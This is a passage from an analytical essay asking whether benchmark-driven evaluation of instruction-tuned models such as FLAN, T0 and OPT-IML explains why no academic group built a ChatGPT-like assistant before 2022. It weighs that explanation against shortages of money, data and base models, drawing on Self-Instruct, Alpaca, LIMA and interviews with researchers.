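Experiments like this are a good reason to use automatic scores during development, but a weaker reason to skip human judgement of the finished model or to have people judge only benchmark answers. *TuringAdvice* (2020) had already described a test of open-ended help. Each round used 200 popular requests for advice posted on Reddit in the previous two weeks, and three crowdworkers judged whether each piece of machine-written advice was more helpful than a person's. Researchers could have run a similar test on FLAN or T0, though the studies of 2021 would have given them reason to worry about who the raters were.

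### What the scores could register

The complaint that the held-out-task goal drew research away from helpful assistants combines three claims, and the evidence for each is different. The claims are that the scores could not measure open-ended help, that they influenced which data and methods researchers chose, and that they are the reason no academic group built something like ChatGPT.

The claim about open-ended help largely holds, since rank classification requires no writing and ROUGE-L depends on reference answers.

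The GENIE results show that word overlap can miss large differences in quality even in translation, where the source sentence limits what a good answer can contain. Raters gave one set of human translations 75.2 points out of 100 and the smallest of four baseline models 50.7, but both scored 59.3 on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference. A request for advice has many more good answers than a sentence to translate, so overlap should be even less informative there.

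In the Self-Instruct experiments, the benchmark score predicted how models ranked on everyday requests, even though it did not measure this directly. The exception was models tuned on the benchmark's own training tasks. Academic groups were building models of this kind, so the score was least reliable for the models that researchers most relied on it to evaluate.

### Data that researchers left out

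The influence on data and methods is easier to establish, because researchers recorded several of their decisions. Iyer and colleagues removed dialogues from OPT-IML after the average benchmark score fell. They also deleted prompts that reversed a dataset's task, because these blurred the line between training and test categories. Honovich and colleagues used ROUGE-L to choose between ways of generating instructions, and Longpre and colleagues relied partly on MMLU to decide how much of each source to include.

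The deletions are the strongest evidence that the held-out-task goal affected the training data. A collection may be full of short answers because those were the datasets available, in which case a different test would have changed little. But Iyer and colleagues already had the dialogues and the reversed prompts, so scarcity cannot explain why they removed them.

No one asked people to compare the versions of OPT-IML with and without the dialogues, so it is unknown how much difference these choices made to users. Researchers also did not always follow held-out-task scores. BigScience, for example, built BLOOM as a causal decoder although another design had done best in its comparison.

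Habits and tools may have had a similar effect. One researcher interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues said that "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". PromptSource, the tool used to write T0's prompts, made it easy to turn an existing dataset into instructions, but it didn't help researchers find out what people wanted to ask.

Many researchers also cared about the older tasks for their own sake. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, told Quanta Magazine that he had worked a lot on sentiment classification, and that questions the field once considered central had become peripheral compared with generating text. A benchmark of classification tasks tested what researchers with those interests cared about.

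### Why no academic group built a ChatGPT

The main rival explanation is that academics lacked user requests, paid labelers and large models. Interviewees told Gururaja and colleagues that large systems were increasingly out of academics' reach, and one feared that the field was "building an upper class of AI". Wang also acknowledges that the Super-NaturalInstructions team could not afford to train some larger models.

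#### Groups with more resources

Lack of money is a poor explanation for why Flan 2022 and OPT-IML kept the held-out-task goal. Google and Meta could pay for raters and large models, and both teams published more than six months after the InstructGPT paper. Super-NaturalInstructions is weaker evidence because it appeared only a month after that paper and 88 people had already contributed tasks.

By late 2022, BigScience had BLOOM, a model as large as GPT-3, and a network of hundreds of researchers, though no product with users. It still tuned BLOOM on benchmark tasks and tested it mainly on held-out ones. It did not try different data, though that might not have produced a good assistant, because BLOOM was weaker than its size suggests.

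Limited communication between companies and academics may have played a part. Bowman told Quanta Magazine that the companies doing much of the early work on large models had never been close to academic language processing, and that the two groups did not talk much. Academics might therefore have seen a result that seemed decisive at OpenAI as just another company claim about a private model.

Google, Anthropic and Meta judged their models by human preference. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Google had LaMDA, Anthropic had an assistant trained on human comparisons, and Meta had put BlenderBot 3 on a public web page, but none of them had a comparable success that year. This weakens the case against the academic measure, because a better way of judging answers was not enough to produce ChatGPT, even at a company with money and human raters.

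#### Cheap models after ChatGPT

Within months of ChatGPT's release, several small teams made usable assistants by tuning existing models on modest amounts of data, as Self-Instruct had just done with GPT-3.

| Model | Base model | Training data | Used a commercial model's output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | About 82,000 examples | Yes, GPT-3 wrote them from 175 human-written tasks |
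| Alpaca | LLaMA | About 52,000 requests with answers | Yes, an OpenAI model wrote them |
| Vicuna | LLaMA | Conversations shared by users | Yes, ChatGPT wrote the replies |
| LIMA | LLaMA | About 1,000 examples | No, people wrote them |

Alpaca and Vicuna are weak evidence about what academics could have done in 2021. Both were trained on answers from OpenAI models, which depended on human data that OpenAI had already paid for, and ChatGPT conversations did not exist before November 2022. All three LLaMA-based models also needed a base model that Meta did not release to researchers until February 2023.

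LIMA's thousand human-written examples avoid the first of these problems but not the second, and later experiments suggest that the base model mattered a great deal. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024), Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues tuned Llama 2 models on several public datasets and had GPT-4 and human experts assess the answers to open-ended requests. When they used LoRA, which changes a model through a small set of extra parameters, increasing the data from 1,000 examples to 52,000 or 326,000 brought no significant improvement. A model tuned this way on 1,000 examples beat one whose parameters had all been trained on 326,000.

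Ghosh and colleagues also found that the LoRA models' word choices differed from the untuned model's mainly in the first 5% of each sentence. They conclude that this kind of tuning mainly teaches a model how to begin a response, and that most of the content comes from pretraining. If so, a university group could have written enough examples to train an assistant in 2021, but the assistant's knowledge would have been limited to that of the public models available that year.

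Those models could still have been more helpful. Flan-Alpaca wrote clearly better answers than Flan-T5, although both were based on T5, which was already public when Sanh and colleagues made T0. The base model was therefore not the only obstacle. But Flan-Alpaca's instructions came from a commercial model, so the comparison doesn't show that academics had the right data.

#### Could academics have written the data?

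OpenAI's SFT model learned from only 12,725 example answers, mostly to prompts labelers had written themselves. To produce that many, the 88 contributors to Super-NaturalInstructions would have had to write about 145 each. That is a lot to ask of volunteers, but they were already writing and reviewing task definitions.

People later wrote public data of this kind, including the Open Assistant conversations. Rankings for reinforcement learning would have been harder to produce, since OpenAI's covered 33,000 prompts.

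Self-Instruct is the hardest case to explain by scarcity alone. For less than $1,000, the team used the original GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced in June 2020, to make a model that came close to an early InstructGPT on everyday requests. A university group could probably have tried this a year earlier, but it would have had to think of the method and rely on OpenAI's paid service, which many colleagues disapproved of.

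Events after ChatGPT's release support both explanations. The goal changed within weeks once someone had shown what a chatbot could do. In December 2022 Thomas Wolf, who had started BigScience, told Nazneen Rajani at Hugging Face that everyone remaining on the research team would now either pretrain models or turn them into instruction followers like ChatGPT. Until then, Rajani told Quanta Magazine, people there had mostly chosen their own research.

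Building a complete model took much longer. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said ChatGPT exposed "a huge gap between OpenAI and everybody else", and that the institute began planning its own models right afterwards. The first, OLMo, did not come out until 2024, even though Beltagy said the institute had more resources than most academic labs.

A shortage of models and money therefore better explains why no university produced a rival to ChatGPT. But the Self-Instruct team tested its models on a few hundred everyday requests without a product or paid graders, so the shortage does not explain why so few other groups did the same. A more plausible cause is that researchers were used to treating held-out benchmark scores as the result that counted.
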